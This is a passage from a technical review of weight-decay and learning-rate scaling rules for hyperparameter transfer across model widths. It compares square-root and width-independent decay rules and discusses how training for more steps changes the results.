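Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, reach a different rule. They want each layer to amplify its input by the same factor at every width. That factor is the typical size of a weight times an alignment term, which grows as √n for random weights and as n for fully aligned ones. In LLaMA-style models, the alignment term grew as about n^0.75, so the weights have to shrink as n^(−0.75). If the learning rate scales as 1/n, this requires the weight decay λ to grow as √n.

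| Decay rule, with hidden learning rate 1/n | λ | Long-run size of a weight | Long-run relative update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | constant | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Square root | √n | n^(−0.75) | n^(−0.25) |
| Independent | n | 1/n | constant |

Fan and colleagues tested the square-root rule at widths from 256 to 2,048 over 20,000 steps. The best base learning rate and base decay both transferred across these widths. The same rule appeared in a two-layer network trained on pure noise, so they attribute it to the architecture rather than the data.

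The experiments cannot easily distinguish the square-root rule from the independent one. Over an eightfold range of widths, the two rules differ by a factor of only 2.8 in λ. In Fan and colleagues' sweeps, a higher decay with a lower learning rate gave almost the same loss, so retuning the learning rate could compensate for much of that difference. Lingle's results are mixed. With independent decay, the best pair of learning rate and decay appeared to transfer, but for one fixed decay value the best learning rate did not. With PyTorch's version, the simplest fix was to use decay only in the large model.

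Weight decay is not essential for transfer either. Kalra and Barkeshli got reliable transfer without it, using SP with μP's embedding learning rate and attention divisor. Adding decay did not stabilise unstable combinations, such as SP with fast-learning gains. Over a fixed 10,000 steps, stronger decay made the loss easier to predict but worse at large width. Kosson and colleagues offer a reason why transfer can work without decay. Normalised weights keep growing, and once the accumulated updates outweigh the initial values, the size of the weights is proportional to the learning rate. The size of the updates relative to the weights then no longer depends on the learning rate, or on how μP scales it.

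### When the data grows with the model

Nearly all of these experiments trained every width for the same number of steps. Laboratories usually train larger models on more data, often about 20 tokens per parameter. The parameter count grows as n², so at a fixed batch size the number of steps also grows as n². Kalra and Barkeshli repeated all sixteen combinations this way. With their batches of about 260,000 tokens, a model of 100 million parameters takes about 7,600 steps and one of a billion takes about 76,000.

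The choice of parameterisation then mattered less for the final loss. At large width, most combinations had almost no loss gap. The exceptions were SP with fast-learning gains and μP with a slow embedding, which both trained unstably. Without weight decay, κ was still negative for most combinations. With stronger decay it rose to about zero, so the loss no longer became less sensitive to learning-rate errors as models grew.

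The usual rule, which keeps ηλ constant across widths, may cause this. It applies the same decay at every step, so a model that trains for 16 times as many steps has its weights shrunk 16 times as often. Under that rule, μP's best learning rate drifted downwards as the models widened. Scaling ηλ as 1/n² keeps the total decay over a run constant. This reduced the drift but changed the shape of the loss curve across widths. Kalra and Barkeshli note that there is no first-principles reason for total decay to stay the same, and do not settle which rule is right. Everett and colleagues also expect that the learning rate will need to fall faster with width when the training data grows with the model.
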